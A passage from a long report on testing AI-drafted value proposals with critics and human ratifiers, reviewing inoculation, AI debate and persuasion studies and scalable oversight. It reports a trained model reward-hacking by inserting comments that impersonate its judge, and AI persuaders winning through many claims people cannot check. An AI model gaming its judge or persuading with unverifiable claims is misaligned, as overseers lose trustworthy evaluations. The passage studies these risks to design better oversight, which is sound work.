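The critic therefore also has to explain why the draft's answer fails. In the example, she might say, "The draft's answer is about teenagers who dislike rules. I am talking about a nine-year-old whose father hits her, and saying that loving parents know best doesn't answer that." This makes it harder for the ratifier to treat the two objections as the same. McGuire's attacks presented counterarguments without trying to answer the refutations, so we can't tell from his experiment how well this would work. Critics should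 also raise objections that the draft never mentions, though the meta-analysis suggests that ratifiers may resist those as well.

Testers can also show some ratifiers only the clauses, without the preamble, examples or answers to objections, and then the criticism. These ratifiers have to vote before they read the full draft, because its refutations may undo the criticism. McGuire found that a defence worked about as well after an attack as before it. When the refutation followed an attack that used the same arguments, belief was 12.31, compared with 12.16 when the refutation came first.

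Suppose the same critics lower approval of the full draft by 8 points and approval of the bare clauses by 24, after subtracting the changes in neutral groups that read each version. The preamble and rebuttals then prevented a further drop of 16 points, whether through good arguments or misleading ones. Testers who used only the full draft would see the 8-point drop and might conclude that the critics' objections were weak.

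If the critics go first, they could also prepare ratifiers to dismiss the other side. They could present a weak version of the proposer's best argument and refute it, leaving ratifiers unwilling to listen to the real one. The testers should therefore apply the same standard to both sides and ask the proposer's supporters whether the critics described their argument fairly.

Another option is to warn ratifiers about inoculation itself, a technique called metainoculation. Banas and Miller (2013) tested it in an experiment with *Loose Change*, a conspiracy film about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Inoculation messages made people more resistant to the film, but less so if the researchers had first warned them that such messages try to influence them. This suggests that a warning can weaken the effect of an inoculating draft, though it may do less if ratifiers have already read the draft.

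The warning could also make people suspicious of a drafter who discloses objections fairly. Testers can check this by giving the warning to some ratifiers of a sound calibration proposal that states its drawbacks openly. If approval of that proposal falls as much as approval of a copy that weakens the objections, the warning has made people distrust rebuttals in general, so honest drafts would lose approval for mentioning drawbacks.

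Waiting may help because inoculation fades, but ratifiers also forget the proposal and the critics' case. How long inoculation lasts seems to depend largely on memory. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises studies in which people were inoculated against misinformation with texts, games or videos, and some later received a booster. In the video study, a booster aimed at memory preserved the full effect at 30 days. Boosters in the text and game studies had no statistically significant advantage.

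A reminder before the delayed vote could act as such a booster. If it repeats the draft's line about parents who love their children, it will renew the weakened objection along with its refutation. So the critics should write their own half of the reminder, and the testers should check that the proposer's half doesn't restate the objection in a form that is easier to refute.

### Training people to resist AI persuasion

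Testers could instead try to prepare the ratifiers by teaching them, before they read the proposal, how AI systems persuade. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word in a text, imitate example answers and choose between responses according to a reward. The exercises include examples of manipulation and show how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

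The final sample was 274 US adults. About half used the tutorial, and the others watched a video on the history of AI. An AI agent then tried to get each participant to donate to a children's charity, hand over money for no stated cause or choose a particular hotel. The tutorial lowered the agent's odds of success by 42 per cent. If half of the untrained participants had given in, about 37 per cent of the trained ones would have. The estimate is uncertain, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction runs from 4 to 65 per cent.

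Resistance is useful only if people resist the right things. A person who refuses every request is hard to persuade but has no discernment, the ability to tell good reasons from bad ones. Fan and colleagues' trained participants seem to have shown general resistance, since they gave in less often in all three scenarios, including the charity one, which the researchers had chosen as an example of ethical persuasion.

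The amounts people gave are only a hint that the tutorial made them more discerning. Among those the agent persuaded, trained participants gave more to the charity than untrained ones, an average of $71.81 against $62.54, and less to the agent that asked for money for no cause, $43.18 against $60.82. But these averages leave out everyone who refused, so the tutorial may have changed which people gave in rather than how well anyone judged the request.

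The hotel results are harder to interpret. The agent steered people by marking certain hotels as "Featured". Trained participants chose its target less often than untrained participants did, yet rated the agent as more ethical, especially on truthfulness and social responsibility. Fan and colleagues treat this scenario as ethical persuasion, so the higher ratings may be fair. The results also show that someone can become less likely to follow an AI system's recommendation while thinking better of the system.

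Labeling a message as AI-written is easier than giving people a tutorial, but Fan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that such labels do not reliably reduce the message's influence. The tutorial did not work by lowering trust in AI more than the video did. Trust fell by similar amounts in both groups, perhaps because both lessons discussed AI's limitations.

Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, uses the distinction between resistance and discernment in a proposal for teaching people about AI. Traditional inoculation protects an attitude a person already has, whereas he wants students to learn when to accept an AI system's output, when to check it and when to ask a human expert. He argues that warnings are not enough and that students have to experience an AI system's mistakes themselves. His evidence is informal observations from his own courses, and he says that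 using inoculation theory this way is still untested.

For ratifiers, the equivalent would be practice on calibration proposals, some sound and some flawed, with an explanation after each. The testers would then use new calibration proposals to see whether the practice had helped. Suppose critics lower untrained ratifiers' approval by 40 points for flawed proposals and 20 points for sound ones. If trained ratifiers' approval drops by 20 and 10 points instead, training has made them harder to persuade and halved the gap the test relies on. If it drops by 38 and 8, they have learned to ignore more of the bad objections while still responding to nearly all the good ones.

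## What debate experiments show about human judges

Practice on calibration proposals will help ratifiers only if people can tell a good objection from a bad one when someone argues well for each. AI safety researchers have tested a similar ability in experiments where people judge arguments about questions with known answers. Some of these experiments use human debaters, and others use AI systems.

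### The debate game

Most of these experiments use some form of debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems whose answers people cannot easily check for themselves. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements for their own answer or against the other's.
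4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won.

Training rewards each system for winning. After training, a user can ask for an answer and skip the debate.

The proposal rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, both debaters do best by telling the truth, because a lie gives the opponent an easy win.

For example, two debaters might disagree about the total of 1,024 numbers when the judge has time to check only one number. The honest debater asks the liar for the totals of the first and second halves of the list. These must add up to the liar's false total, so at least one of them is false. The honest debater picks a half with a false total and asks the liar to split it again. After ten rounds, they reach a single number. The liar says it is 52, but the judge checks the list and sees that it is 47.

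*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also describes debate as eventually narrowing to a claim that is easy to verify. This requires a claim the judge can check and an honest debater who can tell which half of an argument is wrong. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues (2018) asked whether the premise holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

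Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer. They assign that answer at random, so the consultant is right half the time and the judge gains nothing by deferring to it. A ratifier who has read only a draft and its persuasive preamble is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy, while one who reads the critics' case alongside the proposer's reply is closer to a judge in a debate.

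Early results were mixed. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, which did not help them choose. The same group's *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counterarguments, which did not help either. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues let human debaters quote from a text that the judge could not see. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debate and 74 per cent after consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also hid the text from judges and also found that debate beat consultancy. But when Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used weaker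 AI models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone unless there was a hidden text. Some of the gains may therefore have come from the quotations, which gave judges evidence they lacked. Ratifiers can already read the whole draft, so the experiments without a hidden text are more relevant to them.

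### Judges with opposing beliefs

Rahman and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* had 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. A judge's general beliefs were not always a reliable guide to whether a particular claim was true. Someone who trusts masks, for example, might wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

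In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and the judge could question either one. In another 448, a single copy, the consultant, argued for a randomly chosen answer. Debaters and consultants could cite reference sources. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements before and after each type of session.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
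| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

After debate, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher than after consultancy for mainstream judges, but only 4.7 points higher for sceptical ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.2). Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The gap between the groups comes mostly from consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. Each person judged several claims, so the 448 sessions are weaker evidence than 448 separate people would be.

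### A larger study with a smaller effect than its headline

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, each of whom judged one debate or consultancy. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that the researchers expected few people to know well. Participants chose between a true statement and a false one, then read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

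One question was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights, which held back an existing market, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and concluded the idea was not viable. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. Its opponent replied that a country cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

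In the main debate experiment, the accuracy of 92 judges rose from 41.3 per cent to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028). In the consultancy experiment, the accuracy of 80 judges fell from 51.25 per cent to 48.75 per cent, a change easily explained by chance, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The 16-point gain from debate probably overstates the effect. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so part of the rise from 41.3 per cent may be a return towards chance after an unlucky start. With 92 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the final 57.6 per cent runs from about 47 to 68, which includes 50.

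Two of the other experiments allow a better estimate, because their participants also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent among 127 people and from 50.5 to 54.3 per cent among 105. Neither rise was significant by itself. Across all three groups combined, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent among 324 people, of whom 58 moved from the wrong answer to the right one and 25 moved the other way. The combined gain is only 10 points, but it is much less likely to be due to chance.

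Carro and colleagues also asked participants beforehand about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent among the 45 people with the wrong general belief, and from 62 to 70 per cent among the 47 with the right one. Even after the debate, people with the wrong general belief did worse than guessing. Neither change was significant, and the groups were small. The smallest group in the consultancy experiment had only 32 people.

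In another experiment, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing, compared with 50.6 per cent on the original question before reading the debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers, because final accuracy was almost the same as in the experiment where people answered the question they had read about, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from 15 points worse to 13 points better. Critics of a value proposal should therefore not assume that ratifiers who recognise a flaw in one clause will notice the same flaw in another.

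### What the second speaker adds

Accuracy reflects both how often judges correct mistakes and how often they abandon right answers. Both studies give enough figures to separate the two effects. In the table, the debate row for Carro and colleagues combines the three groups above.

| Study and protocol | Reversed a wrong answer | Reversed a right answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% | 3.0 |
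| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% | 1.5 |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 16% | 2.2 |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% | 0.9 |

People corrected their mistakes about as often with one speaker as with two. The second speaker mainly helped people who were already right, by giving them a reason to resist a false argument.

The ratio is how much more likely a reversal is when the first answer was wrong than when it was right, so it works like the likelihood ratio in the critique test. If someone's first answer has an even chance of being wrong, a reversal after debate raises that probability to 75 per cent on the first study's figures and 69 per cent on the second's. After consultancy, the probabilities are 60 and 48 per cent, so a reversal gives little evidence of whether the person was right to change her mind.

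A consultant who argues against the judge's first answer is the nearest equivalent to an unanswered critic. In Rahman and colleagues' study, such consultants persuaded 75 per cent of mistaken judges to change their answers, but also 51 per cent of correct judges. An unanswered critic may therefore lead many ratifiers to withdraw approval that they would have kept had they read a reply. This supports including a reply group in the critique test, even though the draft's own arguments give ratifiers in the critique group more help than these judges had.

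*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives another reason to include a reply. AI models were as persuasive for false claims as for true ones with people who had little confidence in their own answers. Arguments for false claims were relatively less persuasive only with people who were already confident in the truth. Many ratifiers will have little confidence in their views about how an AI system should behave, so they may not resist a false objection unless someone answers it.

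Debate also makes people's confidence more informative. In Rahman and colleagues' study, stated confidence matched accuracy better after debate than after consultancy, though people were overconfident after both. Carro and colleagues found that people who were at least 75 per cent confident after a debate were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all participants. Consultancy raised confidence without raising accuracy. Ratifiers' confidence in their second vote may therefore be more informative if they have heard both sides.

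### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups judge debates better than individuals. For the voting analysis, they sorted 216 existing participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. Under majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. When confident members' votes were given more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

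Voting can improve accuracy because one person's mistake is outvoted if the other two are right. If each of three people has an independent probability p of being right, the majority is right with probability

p²(3 − 2p)

Majority voting makes a group more accurate than its individual members only if they are usually right, and less accurate if they are usually wrong. If three judges decide independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 65 per cent of the time. If each is right 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 43 per cent of the time. Even with weighted voting, groups in which most members began with the wrong general belief were right only 44.4 per cent of the time after the debate.

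The majority of a thousand independent voters will almost certainly be right about a factual claim if 55 per cent of people are likely to judge it correctly after hearing both sides, and almost certainly wrong if only 45 per cent are. So recruiting more ratifiers does not correct a mistake that most of them share.

Discussing a debate did not make judges more accurate. After reading a debate, small groups talked for between three and ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. If ratifiers feel surer after a short conversation, testers should not assume that the ratifiers understand the proposal better. These discussions were far shorter than the five days Oregon's panels spend on a ballot measure, so the result is weak evidence about that kind of deliberation.

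### When people know which answer the AI prefers

In the debate experiments, the researchers assigned the sides, so judges could not simply defer to the AI. But ratifiers know which side the proposer is on, because it wrote the draft. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people in a similar position, who knew that an AI system's answers were usually but not always correct.

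In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. All of them could question GPT-3.5, and half first read arguments it had written for both answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the others, which was not a significant overall benefit. GPT-3.5 was right 75 per cent of the time when asked directly.

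The longer version of Recchia and colleagues' paper (2025) reports that people who had read both arguments did answer significantly more accurately when the AI's own answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so other experiments need to confirm it. But judges who read both arguments were worse calibrated overall, probably because the other judges deferred confidently to an AI that was usually right.

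This result matters for the critique test because the test is mainly meant to catch proposals the proposer got wrong. If most proposals are sound, an average over all of them can hide that benefit, which is another reason to measure survival separately for sound and flawed calibration proposals.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer, then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73 per cent with it and 74 per cent without. Specialists judged that only 39 per cent of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

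Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. But they were doing difficult research in unfamiliar fields, so finding nothing was weak evidence that the answer was correct. Ratifiers who research a proposal alone could make the same mistake, especially if the proposer suggests what to check. Having an independent critic look for problems and show them any it finds is safer.

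Recchia and colleagues say they know of no published test with human judges in which an oversight protocol did better than letting a leading AI model choose an answer and argue for it. Debate's advantage over a consultant that is wrong half the time does not show that it would beat an adviser that is usually right. They also caution that their protocols were simple and that their results provide little evidence about longer debates.

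### Which parts of a value proposal people can check

All these experiments use questions with known correct answers. Carro and colleagues left out subjective questions because a change in someone's beliefs about such questions would not necessarily show better judgement. A value proposal combines claims that people can check with judgements that they can't, so the results apply to only part of it.

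Imagine a clause that says, "The assistant never helps anyone write political advertisements." The preamble says that most of the 1,000 people consulted wanted this rule and that it will reduce false advertising. A critic makes four objections:

- Only 380 of the 1,000 people asked for the rule.
- Another clause requires the assistant to help any lawful business, which includes advertising agencies.
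- The rule would do most harm to small campaigns that can't afford professional writers.
- Freedom to campaign matters more than cleaner advertising.

Ratifiers can check the first objection against the consultation records and the second by reading the two clauses. In both cases, a debate can narrow the disagreement to a few words or a number, as in the example of the long sum. If the proposer says the records show 620 people in favour, someone can count them.

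The third objection is a prediction. Places with similar rules may provide evidence, and a debate can help people weigh it, much as judges weighed evidence about COVID-19. But nobody will know what happens under the rule until the assistant has followed it for some time, and even then people may disagree about whether the rule was the cause.

The fourth has no answer key. Two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about how much campaigning matters. Neither has to lie, so the premise of debate doesn't tell us who should win. The same is true when a critic describes a real drawback and the proposer replies with a real benefit.

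Debate may still help by settling the factual disputes first. A ratifier who knows what the rule does, whom it affects and what other people wanted can decide how much campaigning matters to her, instead of guessing whether the critic's numbers are right. An experiment with an answer key can show that she was less often mistaken about the facts behind her final choice, but not that the choice itself was better.

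Testers can use the checkable claims as a partial answer key. Before the test, people independent of both sides list the factual claims in the draft and the critique and check as many as they can. The ratifiers don't see the results before the second vote. The testers then compare the results with the reasons ratifiers give for changing their minds.

For example, 200 ratifiers might withdraw their approval. Ninety mention the real conflict between the two clauses, 50 repeat the critic's false claim about the consultation, and 60 say that free campaigning matters more to them. The testers correct the false claim and ask the 50 again. If 35 of them return to yes, the number of withdrawals falls to 165. The testers should also correct any false claims in the draft and ask again the ratifiers who stayed with yes because of them. Otherwise, their corrections will only favour the proposer.

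This can identify some reversals that came from a factual mistake, without anyone having to decide which values are correct. It doesn't separate facts from values perfectly, because the reasons people give may not be why they changed their minds.

### Why simulated ratifiers are a poor substitute

Carro and colleagues' results give a reason not to use AI models in place of human ratifiers, even though doing so could save a company time and money. They instructed AI judges to start with a right or wrong general belief, to make them resemble the two groups of people. The table shows how accuracy changed after a debate for judges who started with the wrong belief.

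| Judge with the wrong general belief | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |

The people became more accurate. Three of the models also improved, but by less, and the other two became less accurate. A tester who used either of those two to predict how mistaken people would respond to a debate would have got the direction wrong. Without data from real people, the tester would not know which model to rely on.

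The models' instructions may explain part of this. The researchers told them to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, and some may have given more weight to the first instruction. Real people with mistaken beliefs are not following an instruction to keep them. Anyone who simulates sceptical or religious ratifiers by describing them in a prompt will face the same difficulty.

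Without an assigned belief, the models usually answered correctly before the debate, and debate helped few of them. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop just short of statistical significance. Three small open models also did worse, and their answers depended heavily on the order of the arguments. When Gemma was assigned the right general belief, it answered correctly 72 per cent of the time if the true argument came first and 20 per cent if it came second. All these judges are older than the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

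Simulated judges may also conform when they discuss a question. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, judges in the minority changed their answers 54 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for those in the majority. The groups' accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. A panel of simulated ratifiers could therefore agree on a proposal even if the real public would remain divided.

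The best evidence on the other side comes from Rahman and colleagues, who gave AI judges detailed personas based on different kinds of people. After debate, these judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for people and 69.8 per cent for AI judges without personas. That is a good reason to consider AI judges for factual questions. But a simulation of people that is right more often than they are does not predict their answers accurately.

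Questions of values have no correct answer that would make up for this difference. If 60 per cent of the public would reject a clause that a simulated public approves, the simulation has failed to predict the vote, and its result is not evidence that the clause is right. Even a correct prediction cannot replace people's own approval, since they may want to raise objections or change their minds when they see the final text.

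AI judges could still help by checking the factual claims in the draft and the critique before the ratifiers see them. Testers can measure how often the AI judges those claims correctly, and leave the vote on the proposal to people.

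## When the critics are weaker than the proposer

In most of the AI debate experiments, two copies of the same model argued against each other, so the sides were evenly matched. But a value proposal's critics may argue less well than the proposer, or be unable to find a flaw in its draft. In either case, unsound proposals survive almost as often as sound ones, so survival is only weak evidence that a proposal is sound.

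### Human critics against an AI proposer

The best evidence on how human critics would fare comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI system.

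The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems beat them by 4.6 points. Professional canvassers and the best performers from a persuasion tournament did slightly worse than the debaters. Even the most persuasive individual's estimated effect was 4 points below the AI average.

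Coaching did not close the gap with the AI. For eight hours, 43 of the debaters used a tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Their effect rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and by 4.1 afterwards.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters (95 per cent confidence interval for the difference −1.7 to 1.6 points).

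The unlimited AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the limited AI about 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. But the number of claims may not fully explain persuasion. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54 per cent, which implies that coached debaters made fewer than five per conversation. The limited AI made more than twice as many without being more persuasive.

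People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). They felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

These results are discouraging for a human red team (a group assigned to attack the draft) that has to argue live against an AI proposer. A critic who answers five of the proposer's 37 claims leaves 32 unanswered, and the ratifiers probably won't notice which are false. But each conversation in these experiments had only one persuader, so the experiments don't show what happens when an AI proposer and a human critic address the same ratifier. In *An Autonomous Debating System* (2021), Slonim and colleagues found that an earlier AI system could not match professional debaters' rhetorical performance, but that result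 is weak evidence about today's models. If the effects of a current AI proposer and a human critic added together, equally good cases on both sides would leave the ratifier 4.6 points closer to the proposer's view, enough to decide a close vote. Direct replies might shrink or enlarge that lead.

The AI's advantage was largest with people who initially disagreed with its position. Among those who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the different human groups. In the critique test, critics must likewise persuade people who disagree with them, namely the ratifiers who approve at first. Human critics would therefore be at their weakest relative to AI in this task, which is one reason to use AI critics too.

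The effects had mostly faded by September 2026, when 2,782 people rated the policies again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A later vote would therefore remove most of the proposer's lead, but also nearly all of the human critics' effect. If the first vote is final, a proposal could stay in force long after the arguments for it had lost most of their influence.

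### Equal limits on length and speed

Testers can remove the AI's speed advantage by having critics write their arguments in advance. The researchers disabled pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human persuaders' messages, so the debaters had to compose every message during the conversation. Critics who prepare in advance can spend a week on their case and have colleagues improve it.

Limiting length is harder because the draft itself is meant to persuade. If a 3,000-word preamble defends the clauses and the critics get 600 words, the proposer has five times as much space. Testers can count the preamble and any built-in rebuttals toward the proposer's limit. They can also limit the number of claims, since the AI fitted many more claims than the debaters into messages of the same length. With ten numbered claims a side, each with its source, an independent checker could verify them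 all.

Equal word limits may still favour the proposer. "No two clauses conflict" takes four words, but to refute it a critic has to quote two clauses and describe a case in which an assistant couldn't obey both. Testers could try limits of 300, 600 and 1,200 words on calibration proposals, then choose the limit with the largest difference between how much critics lower approval of flawed proposals and how much they lower approval of sound ones.

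These limits make the argument more even, but they do not help critics find flaws. The debaters could look up familiar arguments about public policy, whereas a new AI draft may contain mistakes that nobody has looked for. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that some are likely to be unlike the mistakes people make. A proposer whose developers select drafts that pass human review would probably have the same problem.

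### When an AI critic helps

AI critics are fast and can read a long draft closely, but they don't always help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested them on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. In one version, a second copy of the model acted as critic and wrote whether it agreed and why. A weaker model judged whether the answer was right.

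The researchers scored the judges on macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The table shows how many points the critic added, and how often judges that reached the correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves instead of relying on what others told them. The ranges cover versions with and without further rounds of argument.

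| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

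The critic helped in the first three pairings, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. When the judge was given simpler instructions, the gain in the first pairing shrank to 7.3 points but remained significant. In all three pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said. Because these two differences occurred together, and there were only five pairings, the experiment can't show which matters more.

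In the successful pairings, judges who heard the critic scored within three points of the critic. This suggests that a critique can raise a judge to about the critic's level but not much beyond it, so mediocre critics would limit even careful ratifiers.

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a single critique gave almost all the benefit. Adding rebuttals changed no more than 6 per cent of verdicts in the pairings where the critic helped. In other experiments, a second speaker seemed to help human judges by protecting them from false arguments. The results may differ because Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with a correct answer. A critic in the critique test must argue against sound proposals too, so the proposer's reply has more to correct.

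Encouragingly, the first condition compares the critic with the judge, not the proposer, so a critic weaker than the proposer might still know enough to help the ratifiers. The experiment didn't test this, since the same model played both proposer and critic. But the models were better at checking answers than at finding them. They solved 60 to 74 per cent of the problems alone and scored 76 to 91 per cent when checking proposed solutions. Part of that difference arises because a guess is often right when the only choices are "correct" and "incorrect".

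All of this evidence comes from code and logic tasks judged by AI models. A judge can check a critic's claim that a program fails by working through the program, but can't settle a disagreement about values that way. Elasky and colleagues describe the extension to less clear-cut tasks as a hypothesis they haven't tested.

### A check to run before the critique test

Testers can turn the two conditions into a check on critics and ratifiers before anyone votes on the draft:

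1. They assemble about 40 calibration proposals, half sound and half flawed.
2. People from the same population as the ratifiers read the proposals without any critics and say which contain a serious flaw.
3. The critics do the same in private, where they are free to call a proposal sound, and point to each flaw they find.
4. New ratifiers read critiques that include a few planted false claims, each of which the text of the proposal refutes. The testers count how many ratifiers notice.

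If people working alone judge 23 of the 40 proposals correctly and the critics judge 30 correctly, the critics can probably help. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the critics' accuracy runs from about 60 to 86 per cent, so even its lower end is just above the 58 per cent that people managed alone. If the critics judge only 25 correctly, their interval runs from about 47 to 76 per cent, and they may be no better than the people they are meant to help. The testers should also compare results for each kind of flaw, because critics who are excellent at finding contradictions may be no better than anyone else at seeing how a rule would hurt a lonely or frightened user.

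For the fourth step, the testers might plant a critique saying that clause 9 lets the assistant sell users' medical records, when the clause forbids it. If most ratifiers repeat the accusation as a reason for voting no, they are taking the critic's word. The testers could then try again with new people, printing each clause beside the objection to it and asking ratifiers to mark the words at fault. They should tell everyone afterwards which claims they planted.

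If either condition fails, the testers should find better critics or help the ratifiers to check before they run the real test.

### Critics who improve with the proposer

Critics who pass this check may not stay good enough as the proposer improves. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied an improving proposer by training a model on competition-style mathematics problems. Its reward was the approval of a weaker judge model, which did not change during training.

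Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. The model learned tricks such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge. These appeared about 90 per cent of the time when training was 30 per cent complete. In another version, the same model also learned to play a critic that argued against each solution and was rewarded whenever the judge rejected it. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic, and stayed high afterwards. A model that learned from the correct answers reached about 77.3 per cent.

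The critic also had to learn, because in preliminary runs, critics that did not change during training were no better than having no critic, or were worse. A company that retrains its proposer every few months may need to retrain its AI critics as well, because the old ones could become easy to satisfy.

A well-trained critic can also correctly classify a solution as wrong but fail to convince the judge. When the researchers used correct answers to train a critic in two ways, it learned to classify solutions accurately but was slow to learn how to persuade the judge of the right verdict. A critic of a value proposal might likewise assess the proposal accurately but fail to persuade ratifiers. Testers would discover this only by looking at ratifiers' votes on calibration proposals.

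Kenton and colleagues found that without a length limit, the critiques grew longer and longer, and the critic soon won almost every time because the judge favoured long text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but the researchers worry that such short critiques can't explain subtle errors.

They also found that letting the model answer the critic kept the judge's verdicts more accurate when the judge was weakened by being stopped from reasoning at length. The reply brought no advantage with the normal judge. Ratifiers who don't understand the subject well may similarly need to hear the proposer's answer more than experts do. The researchers caution that plausible but bad arguments may be much harder to recognise on questions of value than in mathematics.

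Even good oversight methods work less often as the gap between critic and proposer widens. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues studied weaker systems overseeing stronger ones in four games, including debate. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success fell in every game as the stronger system improved.

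Engels and colleagues measured the gap in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. A chess player rated d points below her opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

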